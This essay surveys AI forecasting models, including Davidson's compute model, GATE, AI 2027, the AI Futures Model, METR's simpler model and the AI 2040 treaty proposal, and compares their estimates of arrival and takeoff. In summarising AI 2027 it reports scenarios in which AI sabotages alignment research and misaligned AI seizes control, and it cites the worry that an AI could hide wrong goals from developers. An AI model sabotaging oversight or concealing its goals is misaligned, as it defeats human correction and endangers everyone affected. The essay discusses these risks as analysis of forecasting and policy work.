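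First, if AGI is only three orders of magnitude of compute away, the gap must be smaller than three orders, so low requirements rule out the longest takeoffs. Second, the quickest way to enlarge a training run is to give it a bigger share of existing chips, which requires no new factories. In 2023 that share could still rise by three or four orders of magnitude, and Davidson expected this room to shrink to one or two orders by 2030. If AGI requires relatively little compute, takeoff begins while plenty of room remains, and a developer might cross most of a small gap by buying or renting more of the world's chips. For a gap of two orders, his rough calculation gives a takeoff of two to three years even without any help from AI.

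This need not contradict the backfire model, in which a smaller training requirement goes with a slower takeoff, because the two models measure different periods. The backfire model's takeoff starts close to full automation, while Davidson times the approach to that point. He makes a similar point about the period after AGI, noting that if AGI needed less than 10²⁸ FLOP, developers might not be able to run enough copies to accelerate research much.

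The relationship between arrival and takeoff depends on which input is uncertain. A forecaster who is unsure how hard AGI is should expect early arrival to go with fast takeoff, while one who is confident about the difficulty but unsure of the gap should expect it to go with slow takeoff. Cotra's remark that people who expect a slower takeoff also expect a longer wait fits the first case, and Raemon's suspicion that a smoother takeoff comes sooner fits the second, so they can both be right.

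### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times to allow for uncertainty, drawing each input at random from a range. He then did the same with a lower median requirement for AGI, about 10³¹ FLOP. The Open Philanthropy report gives these results, with takeoff lengths that assume AGI arrives before 2100.

| Percentile | AGI date, median requirement 10³⁶ | Takeoff | AGI date, median requirement 10³¹ | Takeoff |
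|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029 | 0.8 years | 2027 | 0.5 years |
| 20th | 2032 | 1.2 years | 2028 | 0.7 years |
| 50th | 2043 | 2.9 years | 2033 | 1.7 years |
| 80th | 2070 | 7.6 years | 2044 | 3.9 years |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 years | 2054 | 6.1 years |

Each column of the table is sorted separately, so the arrival date and takeoff length in a row, such as 2029 and 0.8 years, do not come from the same simulated future.

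The simulations' median takeoff of about three years is shorter than the five years from Davidson's best-guess inputs, for two reasons. Low compute requirements rule out wide gaps, which lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. Some simulations also make AI research much easier to automate than other work.

Davidson adjusted these figures to reach his own estimates. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because capability might jump, and otherwise stretched takeoff by about 30 percent to allow for delays in putting AI to use. This gave probabilities of about 25 percent for a takeoff of less than a year, 50 percent for less than three years and 80 percent for less than ten. With the lower requirement, they rose to about 40, 70 and 90 percent respectively. He called all of these estimates unstable.

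Davidson expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year unless people deliberately slowed it. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the model on his blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a rough calculation behind this. If 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If it takes a hundred times as much work by the time AGI exists, that is 4 million researcher-years. The computers that trained AGI could run perhaps 100 million copies of it, which would finish the work within about a month. The estimate assumes that the copies can work in parallel without getting in one another's way or waiting for experiments.

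### How the dates have fared

The dates from Davidson's original settings now look too late. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later joint forecast of arrival and takeoff, reports that those settings gave AGI in 2040, slightly earlier than the median in his report. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

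One of Davidson's deliberately low guesses was for software progress. Most measurements in 2023 showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming two and a half years for AGI, and said that a bolder assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation language models need for the same performance halves about every eight months. In the simplified calculation, that pace adds about 0.45 orders of magnitude a year to *g*, compared with 0.12 for Davidson's.

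Spending also rose early. In 2023 he put investment in AI software and hardware at tens of billions of dollars a year, while *GATE* puts spending on computing for AI at around $200 billion for 2024. The two figures may not cover exactly the same things, but the increase is large. According to Alexander, Davidson's guess for the "wake up" was about 2034, which Alexander already thought was far too late when he reviewed the model.

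Recent fast progress brings AGI nearer by reducing the orders of magnitude of compute still needed, but it shortens takeoff only if the higher rate of growth continues. A forecaster who updates the arrival date on newer data therefore has to decide whether the recent pace will last before saying anything about takeoff.

### GATE: the same ingredients inside an economy

*GATE*, which the research organisation Epoch AI released in March 2025, uses the same basic chain. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, automation raises output, and some of that output pays for more computing. It differs mainly in how it models investment. Davidson assumed growth rates for spending before and after the "wake up", and admitted these were crude. In *GATE* an imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital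 to maximise the discounted value of consumption over time.

Investment therefore depends on how much the planner expects to gain from automation and how patient the planner is. A lower discount rate leads to more early spending, which raises *g* and so affects both arrival and takeoff. The planner normally foresees the whole path of automation and counts every benefit of research, including those a private company could not capture, so real companies would probably invest less. Optional settings reduce the apparent return on research or make the planner uncertain about whether full automation is possible.

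The feedback also differs, because Davidson's AI does research directly, whereas in *GATE* automation makes the economy richer, which lets the planner spend more on research. *GATE* leaves out AI's effect on productivity outside AI hardware and software, and says this may make its economic estimates too low.

The two models also define the gap differently. *GATE* defines it as a share of the distance from the largest existing training run to AGI, with a default of 0.55. It uses a training requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, a rough central value from Cotra's report, and starts from a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. AGI is then about 10.8 orders of magnitude away, and the gap is about 5.9. Lowering the requirement to 10³³ FLOP shortens the distance to 7.3 orders and the gap to 4.0. At one order a year, that brings AGI forward by 3.5 years and shortens takeoff by almost two.

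Because of this choice, *GATE* ties early arrival to fast takeoff whenever the requirement changes. Davidson's model lets the two inputs vary separately, subject to a limit and a moderate correlation. A *GATE* user can still separate arrival time from takeoff speed by changing the share. *GATE* describes the share as the main control over whether automation is rapid or gradual, and recommends a range of 0.4 to 0.8.

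With its median settings, *GATE* predicts AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. That is fairly close to the result of Davidson's model with newer data, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both models take their training requirement from Cotra's report.

### A few uncertain inputs

Davidson's model has sixteen main inputs and about fifty minor ones. In his own tests, the training requirement matters most for takeoff speed and the gap matters second most. He had the least direct evidence for these two inputs. *GATE* allows a requirement anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, which at one order of magnitude a year spreads the arrival date over eight years. Davidson's range for the gap, one to eight orders of magnitude, spreads takeoff almost as widely, and adding more equations about research and investment narrows neither range.

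Biological anchors are little help in estimating how much compute AGI requires, because different anchors give very different answers. Cotra estimates that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years, twelve orders of magnitude below Davidson's median for AGI. The AI Futures Project argues that the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete is now better evidence, and uses it to set the requirement instead.

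Alexander also raised the possibility that forecasters adjust their inputs until the result seems reasonable. Davidson's date of 2043 was close to common opinion in 2023. By then Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040, partly because Davidson's work persuaded her. Davidson's model is essentially hers with an extra source of acceleration, so Alexander thought it should give an earlier date than hers and suggested that one of them needed to revise. He was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff because there was no settled opinion for it to match.

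Alexander also tried changing the inputs in the online version. The date changed easily, but the acceleration of research near AGI was harder to remove. It disappeared if extra researchers added almost nothing to progress, or if the tasks AI could not do held up nearly everything else. Davidson's "conservative" settings also removed it, even after he restored those two inputs to their usual values. The acceleration is thus less sensitive to the inputs than the date is, but it still depends on how 100 million artificial researchers would work together, and economic data offer no close precedent for that.

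AI's progress in board games suggests that takeoff might be much longer. AI took decades to go from beginner to champion in chess, Go and draughts, and Davidson acknowledges that this is a reason to doubt a forecast that AI will cross the human range at most work in under ten years. He replies that those projects had less funding and no AI helping with the research, and that the range among professionals, which matters for automating jobs, is narrower than the range between beginners and champions. He lists the question as a priority for further study.

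Researchers at MIRI object to the scale itself because they think someone may find a new kind of AI that works much better than present methods. In that case, neither the requirement nor the gap would be much use for predicting arrival or takeoff. Davidson put the probability of a jump around human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress at about 6 percent.

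## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model: two forecasts, then a joint one

Davidson's model produced a range of possible futures, while *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described one in detail, with a date for each event. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI by then, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

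Lifland summarises the scenario's plot in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By early 2026, AI has made software progress at OpenBrain, the leading American company, 1.5 times as fast as people could achieve alone. In early 2027, OpenBrain's systems come close to doing all of its coding, and China steals them. AI then speeds up AI research, and going from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year.

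During that year OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain keeps racing, and misaligned AI gains control and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which happens to work.

The plot of AI 2027 depends more on the length of takeoff than on the year. With China only a few months behind, OpenBrain can pause only briefly. Lifland said the team tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if alignment needed more than two or three months, but couldn't find a realistic one. They would have had the same trouble with a story set in 2035 if takeoff were as short and the race as close.

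### Two forecasts behind one date

AI 2027 treated 2027 as close to the most likely year for AI to overtake people, but gave less than even odds of that happening by then. The median was later than the most likely year because the forecast had a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the project began in 2024 and 2028 when the scenario came out. Lifland's was 2031.

Several supporting forecasts accompanied the story, on subjects including computing power and the goals AI might have. One, on arrival, estimated when there would be a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that would match an AI company's whole coding staff even if every coder were as good as the company's best, worked thirty times as fast and had thirty copies. Another, on takeoff, estimated how long AI would take to get from there to superintelligence.

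The arrival forecast relied on work by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. One version of the forecast extended the trend in time horizons until they were long enough for a superhuman coder. With every input at its median, it gave September 2028 if horizons doubled at a steady rate and January 2027 if each doubling took less time than the last. A second version had a median of December 2028. Lifland distrusted both and put his own median at 2030.

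For takeoff, AI 2027 listed a series of milestones and estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each one to the next. It then divided each estimate by how much AI would speed up research during that step. If people would need four years for a step and AI made research ten times as fast, the step would take about five months. The calculation started at the superhuman coder, whenever it arrived, and assumed no growth in computing power afterwards.

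The story did not follow directly from either forecast, though the takeoff forecast did influence the spacing of its milestones. Lifland said the authors finished both forecasts late in the project and used them mainly to explain their reasoning. Moving the story to 2028, or making takeoff twice as slow, would have required extensive rewriting.

The arrival forecast also contained mistakes, some of which Lifland's team corrected after Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal pointed them out. Lifland rejected titotal's broader argument that such forecasts have little value.

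### One model in three stages

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with the AI Futures Model, which uses one set of equations from the present day to the limits of intelligence. It divides the future into three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The model starts from METR's trend and a guess about the time horizon such an AI would need. It then adjusts the date for slower growth in computing power and staff, which delays arrival, and for AI's help with research, which brings it forward. The model also projects that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

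The second stage concerns research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, but the company still needs computing power to run them and good judgement about which to run. The stage ends when AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher. It goes quickly if AI already has good taste when coding is automated, or if its taste improves rapidly.

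In the third stage, AI does all AI research, and the model simulates how fast AI improves itself. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades, and further progress has to wait for more computing power.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replaces a leading AI project's whole coding staff, using 5 percent of its computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Matches the best human researcher's taste and makes all the project's human researchers obsolete |
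| Top-expert-dominating AI | Is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceeds the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional |

In this section, takeoff means the period from the Automated Coder to superintelligence unless another starting point is given. The AI Futures Model is built around AI research, and it calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough.

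In 2026 the authors restated the Automated Coder milestone as the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One reader objected that no company will face that choice, so forecasters could disagree about whether the milestone had passed. An author accepted the objection but said the alternatives they had considered seemed worse.

### When doublings get shorter

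A fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of AI's capabilities to take less time than the one before. The original takeoff forecast expressed this as a condition on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. If *b* is the length of one doubling divided by the length of the previous one, then:

*b* = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

Here *r* measures the returns to research. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of uplift takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research effort as the last. But AI that has just doubled its uplift supplies effort twice as quickly, so the formula divides by two. Doublings get shorter if *r* is greater than 1. *AI 2027* used values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points, so *b* is between 0.64 and 0.78, and about 0.7 overall.

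The length of takeoff is very sensitive to *b*. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and superintelligence is ten doublings away. If *b* = 1, takeoff lasts five years, as in the earlier illustration of Bostrom's definition. It lasts about nineteen months if *b* = 0.7 and thirteen years if *b* = 1.2.

The December model estimates a similar *b* for a simplified case in which AI has automated all AI research and only its taste keeps improving. This is called a taste-only singularity if the doublings get shorter. The result depends on how much more value top researchers get from an experiment than median ones, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With median inputs, each doubling requires about 2.4 times as much effort as the last, so *b* is 1.2 and the doublings get longer.

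The uncertainty around that median is large. Doublings get shorter in 38 percent of simulations, and in 17 percent they shorten at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*'s median case. Takeoffs in the model are faster than these values of *b* suggest, because computing power keeps growing and better coding still helps a little.

### Five years later, but not five times slower

The December post reports results for the superhuman coder from both the old and new models, using Lifland's inputs, so the two can be compared directly. In the new model, the median date is about five years later, and the chance that the coder arrives before the old median is 9 percent.

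In single runs with every input at its median, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model didn't account for software improvements getting harder to find, and an error made its early speed-up too large. Revised inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and a limit on computing power for experiments each added roughly a year.

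The takeoff forecast changed less. The median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence became longer, but the forecast probability of a takeoff at least as fast as *AI 2027*'s median was still 38 percent. The share of simulations in which doublings get shorter is also 38 percent, but that is a separate measure. Many simulations match *AI 2027*'s pace without its value of *b* because growth in computing power makes up the difference.

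Lifland then adjusted the model's output to reach his own forecast. He moved arrival and takeoff in opposite directions.

| | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of the Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Chance of reaching superintelligence within one year of it | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of it | 43% | 60% |

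He forecast a later arrival than the model did because it might contain mistakes he had not found and might underestimate shortages of training data. He forecast a faster takeoff because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip manufacturing and the wider economy. These effects take longer to matter than AI's effect on software, so the adjustment changes the three-year figure much more than the one-year figure. He also thought companies with vast amounts of AI labour would shift to research that needs less computing power.

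Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on arrival because few people have studied the intelligence explosion. He also moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones.

### Why early arrival comes with fast takeoff

In the December model, earlier arrival tends to come with faster takeoff. Among simulations that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, 35 percent have doublings that shorten more sharply than in *AI 2027*'s median case, about twice the share among all simulations (17 percent).

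The AI Futures Model gives two reasons for the correlation. First, some inputs determine how much automation speeds up research both before and after the automated coder arrives. An input that makes research more responsive to AI labour would therefore shorten both the time until the coder arrives and the takeoff that follows. Second, the simulations link how fast AI improves at coding to how fast it improves at research taste. Part of the correlation thus comes from an assumption about AI skills built into the model, so the output is not independent evidence for the correlation.

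Kokotajlo doubted the correlation. He suspected that takeoff after a late arrival might be extremely fast, because vast amounts of computing power would have built up by then. The first methods to reach the milestone might also use computing power inefficiently, leaving AI a lot of room to improve them. This resembles the compute overhang behind OpenAI's 2023 grid, though Kokotajlo was describing a buildup through ordinary growth over many years, while OpenAI's supporters had worried about one during a pause.

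Growth in computing power may support the opposite conclusion. Lifland expects that growth to slow considerably in the 2030s, so an AI that arrives in 2040 would start with more machines but gain new ones more slowly. Whether the larger stock or the slower growth matters more depends on how much researchers can achieve by using existing machines better, and the model's median inputs suggest that they soon run into limits.

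Forecasters can still disagree about each variable independently, despite the correlation. In a comment published with the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Lifland traced his differences with Kokotajlo to particular inputs. They disagreed about arrival mainly because of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs at an 80 percent success rate, which Kokotajlo put at one year of work and Lifland at 125 years. Using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's forecast delayed arrival by fourteen months. They disagreed about takeoff mainly because of how quickly research taste improves. Using Lifland's lower rate lengthened Kokotajlo's takeoff from 1 year to 1.75 years.

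Forecasters can also expect an early arrival and a slow takeoff, a combination the model makes less likely. One commenter on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the Automated Coder slightly earlier than Lifland did but expert-level AI later, which implies a slower takeoff.

### Medians cannot be subtracted

Readers often estimate the length of takeoff by subtracting one median date from another, which can be badly wrong. In the AXRP interview, recorded before the April update, Lifland's median date was about 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for AI that matches top experts. Those dates are three years apart, but his median time between the two milestones was about fifteen months.

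Suppose, for example, that the wait for the Automated Coder is equally likely to be two, four or ten years, and that the climb afterwards is equally likely to be six months, one year or six years. If the two are independent, there are nine equally likely totals, with a median of eight years. Subtracting the median wait of four years leaves four years, but the median climb is only one year. The long tails push the median total above the sum of the separate medians, which is five years.

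In the same interview, Lifland gave a median of two years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence and an 80th percentile of about ten years. Planning only for the median ignores a substantial chance of a takeoff several times as long.

### How the press reported the revision

In January 2026 several news outlets reported the December model as a postponement of the whole scenario. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's headline, *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), presented the change as a reprieve. TechCentral.ie reported that the later coding date moves superintelligence to 2034 and "sidelines speculation" about when AI might cause human extinction.

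The December forecast put arrival later but still gave a large chance of a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*. When the model came out, Kokotajlo wrote that he expected basically the same sequence of events as in that scenario, perhaps taking a year or two longer.

Some articles also exaggerated the change in date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, criticised the Guardian, the Independent and others for comparing the most likely year in the old story with a later date from the new model that was not its most likely year. The outlets had also attributed results based on Lifland's inputs to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

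These dates had moved much more in earlier years. In 2018 Kokotajlo's median was around 2070, in early 2020 it was about 2050, and by the end of 2022 it was 2027. Lifland and colleagues added that takeoff is at least as important to forecast as arrival but gets far less attention. The scenario's title may have contributed, since Lifland told AXRP that naming it after a year made people focus on the date more than the team had expected.

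### The forecasts in 2026

The dates moved earlier again in April, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts also moved about a year and a half earlier.

New evidence on task length caused most of the change. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The takeoff forecasts changed very little, though Kokotajlo's became slightly faster.

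In the latest quarterly update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two more ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers. They give the speed-up method the most weight, partly because it is easier to say what speed-up an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon or revenue it would have. Their simpler version of this method, with three inputs, gives similar results to the full model.

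The simple version assumes that the excess speed-up, meaning the speed-up minus one, grows exponentially. A tool with no effect has an excess of zero. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled engineers' speed in August 2026, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would give a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes with other inputs, several of which come from the estimates he considered.

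| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Speed-up at Automated Coder | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

Large disagreements about today's speed-up move the date by only about a year in either direction, because each doubling offsets much of the difference. One reader objected that even a very large speed-up does not show that a company could do without its programmers, since multiplying the output of zero people still gives zero. The full model partly accounts for this by letting some hard coding tasks remain unautomated long after the rest, but the exact level at which AI no longer needs human help is still a guess.

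Forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and speed-up gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Lifland and colleagues somewhat more confident. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before setting his speed-up estimates. All three methods also use the same projections of computing power, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

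The authors also compared real events with *AI 2027* and estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. At 75 percent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The comparison covers only the part of the story whose dates have passed. Takeoff might run at a different pace from the progress leading up to it, so the comparison gives little support to the story's one-year takeoff.

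In August, forecast arrival became slightly earlier and modelled takeoff somewhat slower. The forecasters had realised that a company must train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff. They made this change partly for AI 2040, their later proposal for slowing AI by agreement. Lifland partly offset the slowdown by raising his estimate of how quickly research taste improves.

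Brendan Halstead, a co-author, adjusted the model's estimates of the time from the Automated Coder to expert-level AI. He capped many of the longest estimates to allow for AI that helps build chips. In a quarter of runs, he set a minimum of six months because a simplified mathematical model might miss steps in real research.

All the August forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, which some earlier forecasts had left unclear. A government could therefore make AI arrive much later without showing that the technical forecast was wrong.

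A commenter on the post noted that Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI was less than two and a half years away, and that Lifland's was still later by about the same margin as before. Another reader asked Lifland and colleagues whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the forecast. One of them thought it had not, because the forecast already included a series of steadily more powerful models.

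### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and a small change in one of them can move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls how much faster each doubling of the time horizon comes than the last. Thomas Kwa of METR thought time horizons were too poorly defined to determine its value. He built a model with eight parameters and describes it in METR's February 2026 research note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

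Kwa's model calculates research output from human labour *L*, computing power *C* and the share *f* of research tasks that AI can do:

research output = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

As in Davidson's model, automating 99 percent of tasks makes people's labour a hundred times as effective. The exponent α reduces the benefit, because more labour helps less when researchers are short of computing power. Research output raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, which in turn raises *f*.

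Kwa deliberately chose the pessimistic assumptions that AI never automates every task, that improvements in capability do not speed up by themselves, and that tasks AI can do cannot substitute for tasks it can't. In the median simulation, AI still automates 99 percent of AI research in 2032. Most simulations reach between 300 and 3,000 times the research output by 2035.

The date is most sensitive to how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate a larger share of research. Kwa had spent about fifteen hours on the project and did not put much weight on the exact year. But he concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

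His result supports an arrival in the early 2030s without assuming that time horizons grow to infinity. But 99 percent automation of AI research is a different milestone from replacing every coder, so its date is not a direct check on the forecast for the Automated Coder.

Kwa presents the model as a forecast of arrival only. It has no separate variable for research taste, which drives the later stages of the AI Futures Model. He warns that takeoff could be faster than his results suggest if superhuman taste makes research much more efficient. This limitation helps separate arrival from takeoff, because two models can agree closely about arrival even though only one has a mechanism for takeoff.

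One of Kwa's results also bears on Kokotajlo's doubt about late arrival. In simulations where automation comes around 2030, human and AI coders together have much less computing power per coder than today. In those where it comes around 2035, they have about as much per coder as today. With the later arrival, AI researchers would be less short of computing power for their experiments, which is one way a late arrival could lead to a faster takeoff.

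### What the evidence of 2026 measures

Task-length trends are mainly evidence about arrival time. In the AI Futures Model, time horizons help determine when the Automated Coder arrives but have no direct effect after that, when research taste and more efficient coding drive progress.

The trend is hard to interpret. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, which could be the start of the sharp rise that the authors expect shortly before full automation. In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned towards a different explanation, that companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. They cannot keep increasing that spending at the same rate. Other benchmarks had accelerated too, although there is no theoretical reason to expect them to rise towards infinity. He also worried that METR might stop measuring time horizons by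 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to create and test on people.

Evidence on research speed-up affects both variables but is much weaker. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported coding speed-up rose from 1.25 times with a model released in September 2025 to 4 times with one the company announced in April 2026. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one is a median for heavy users of the company's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean. Staff may also overestimate how much their own product helps them. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

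Epoch AI estimated how much engineering effort each contributor put into a day's work on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The estimates rose sharply between late 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch cautions that they are not causal evidence, because it used language models to judge the effort and had no comparison with engineers working without AI.

Faster coding speeds up AI research by a smaller factor. In Kwa's model, α lies between about 0.1 and 0.35, so even a hundredfold gain in the effectiveness of research labour raises research output only about 1.6 to 5 times if computing power stays the same. A company could therefore be close to automating its coding, and so near arrival, while its overall research sped up too modestly for a fast takeoff to be near.

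OpenAI found that its models' prediction scores improved much faster after February 2026, but Pachocki attributed that acceleration only partly to automation, so it may not mean that takeoff has begun. An acceleration caused by investment would reverse if spending grew more slowly, whereas gains from AI's own research could continue to build on themselves.

Research taste would be the most informative thing to measure for takeoff, since Lifland calls its rate of improvement by far the most important input. He told AXRP that nobody had really studied it in public. By August 2026, P-Zero Research had preliminary, unpublished results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Halstead took this as a reason to expect the Automated Coder sooner as well, reasoning that human-level taste suggests human-level coding is near.

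The results measure research taste at one point, while takeoff depends mainly on how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows. Problems with checkable answers may also be easier than choosing a research direction whose value becomes clear only after months of work. In December 2025, Kokotajlo predicted that the next year would bring little evidence about takeoff, and that disputes over how to model takeoff would matter more than better estimates of the inputs.

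## AI 2040: a plan to lengthen takeoff by agreement

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which governments decide how long takeoff lasts. The United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, companies in the scenario would have built it in 2030. The six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, call the proposal Plan A and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

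Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains its ground rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under these rules, America makes only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interest and cheat when it benefits them. The deal therefore has to work even if each side expects the other to break it.

### Ten years instead of one

The story begins much like *AI 2027*. After a series of alarming models in the late 2020s, the US government concludes that it has lost control of the race, and the president proposes a joint system of regulation to China.

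| Period | What AI can do | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s | Comes close to automating AI research | An open race, until the two countries agree |
| Early 2030s | Rises towards the best human ability | A shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time |
| Mid-2030s to about 2040 | Matches top human experts | A pause, while AI works on alignment |
| About 2040 | Becomes superintelligent | Aligned AI, after a handover of some powers |

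During the early 2030s, capability rises mainly because companies use more computing power. Governments hold back improvements in algorithms because they most fear AI that rapidly improves its own software. Alexander writes that the later pause would last about ten years, though the dates in his account leave only about five. The end date is flexible, and he would wait until 2100 if trustworthy AI advised it.

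Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years, but how much of that delay counts as later arrival and how much as slower takeoff depends on the milestone used for arrival. If arrival means AI that is about to automate AI research, the deal begins at about that point, so nearly all the delay lengthens takeoff. Larsen described the plan this way in Axios' *First look* (2026), saying that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

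If arrival means AI that matches top experts, the plan delays arrival as well as lengthening takeoff. AI would reach that level in the mid-2030s with a deal, but by 2030 at the latest without one, since superintelligence would arrive that year.

| Arrival milestone | Delay to arrival | Takeoff without a deal | Takeoff under Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI close to automating AI research | Little or none | About 1 year | About 10 years |
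| AI that matches top human experts | About 5 years | Under 1 year | About 5 years |

The plan is meant to avoid the one-year takeoff, but the authors do not treat it as certain. Lifland's forecast to AXRP implies roughly a one-in-five chance that takeoff would last as long as Plan A's even without a treaty.

The plan does much less to slow AI's effect on the economy. In their introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that the economy in the scenario grows by about 85 percent in 2032–33. Governments then cap growth at one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. According to a footnote in the scenario, world output grows roughly 200-fold over the 2030s, an average of 70 percent a year.

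Under Christiano's test, this could still count as a slow takeoff. Three years of ordinary 3 percent growth followed by one year of 85 percent growth would multiply output by 1.03³ × 1.85, or about 2.02. If the 85 percent applies to the whole world, output would have doubled over four years before it first doubled in one.

### How long a slowdown should last

Kokotajlo told the podcast that a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment. He expects developers to have to stop several times and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. An AI with the wrong goals might also hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers could not rely on quick trial and error. He thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade, while a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might need a few years.

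Plan A also gives reasons not to wait too long. Alexander considers the most important to be that agreements fall apart. He cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. A secret project using hidden chips might also start its own intelligence explosion, though Plan A estimates that this would take more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms will eventually make it possible to train a dangerous system on a university-sized computer, which inspectors could not reliably find. Alexander adds that delay prolongs other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that aligned AI might help to prevent.

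The authors chose a period meant to be long enough for alignment research and short enough for the treaty to survive. They are much less sure that it is long enough than the timetable suggests. Kokotajlo doubts that even ten years would be enough, and the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

### How the agreement would hold back progress

Only a few companies design advanced chips, and only a few factories make them. Under Plan A, governments would require these firms to sell only to licensed customers and let inspectors from both countries check compliance. Officials would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other side could audit. According to Alexander, the authors expect officials to find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way.

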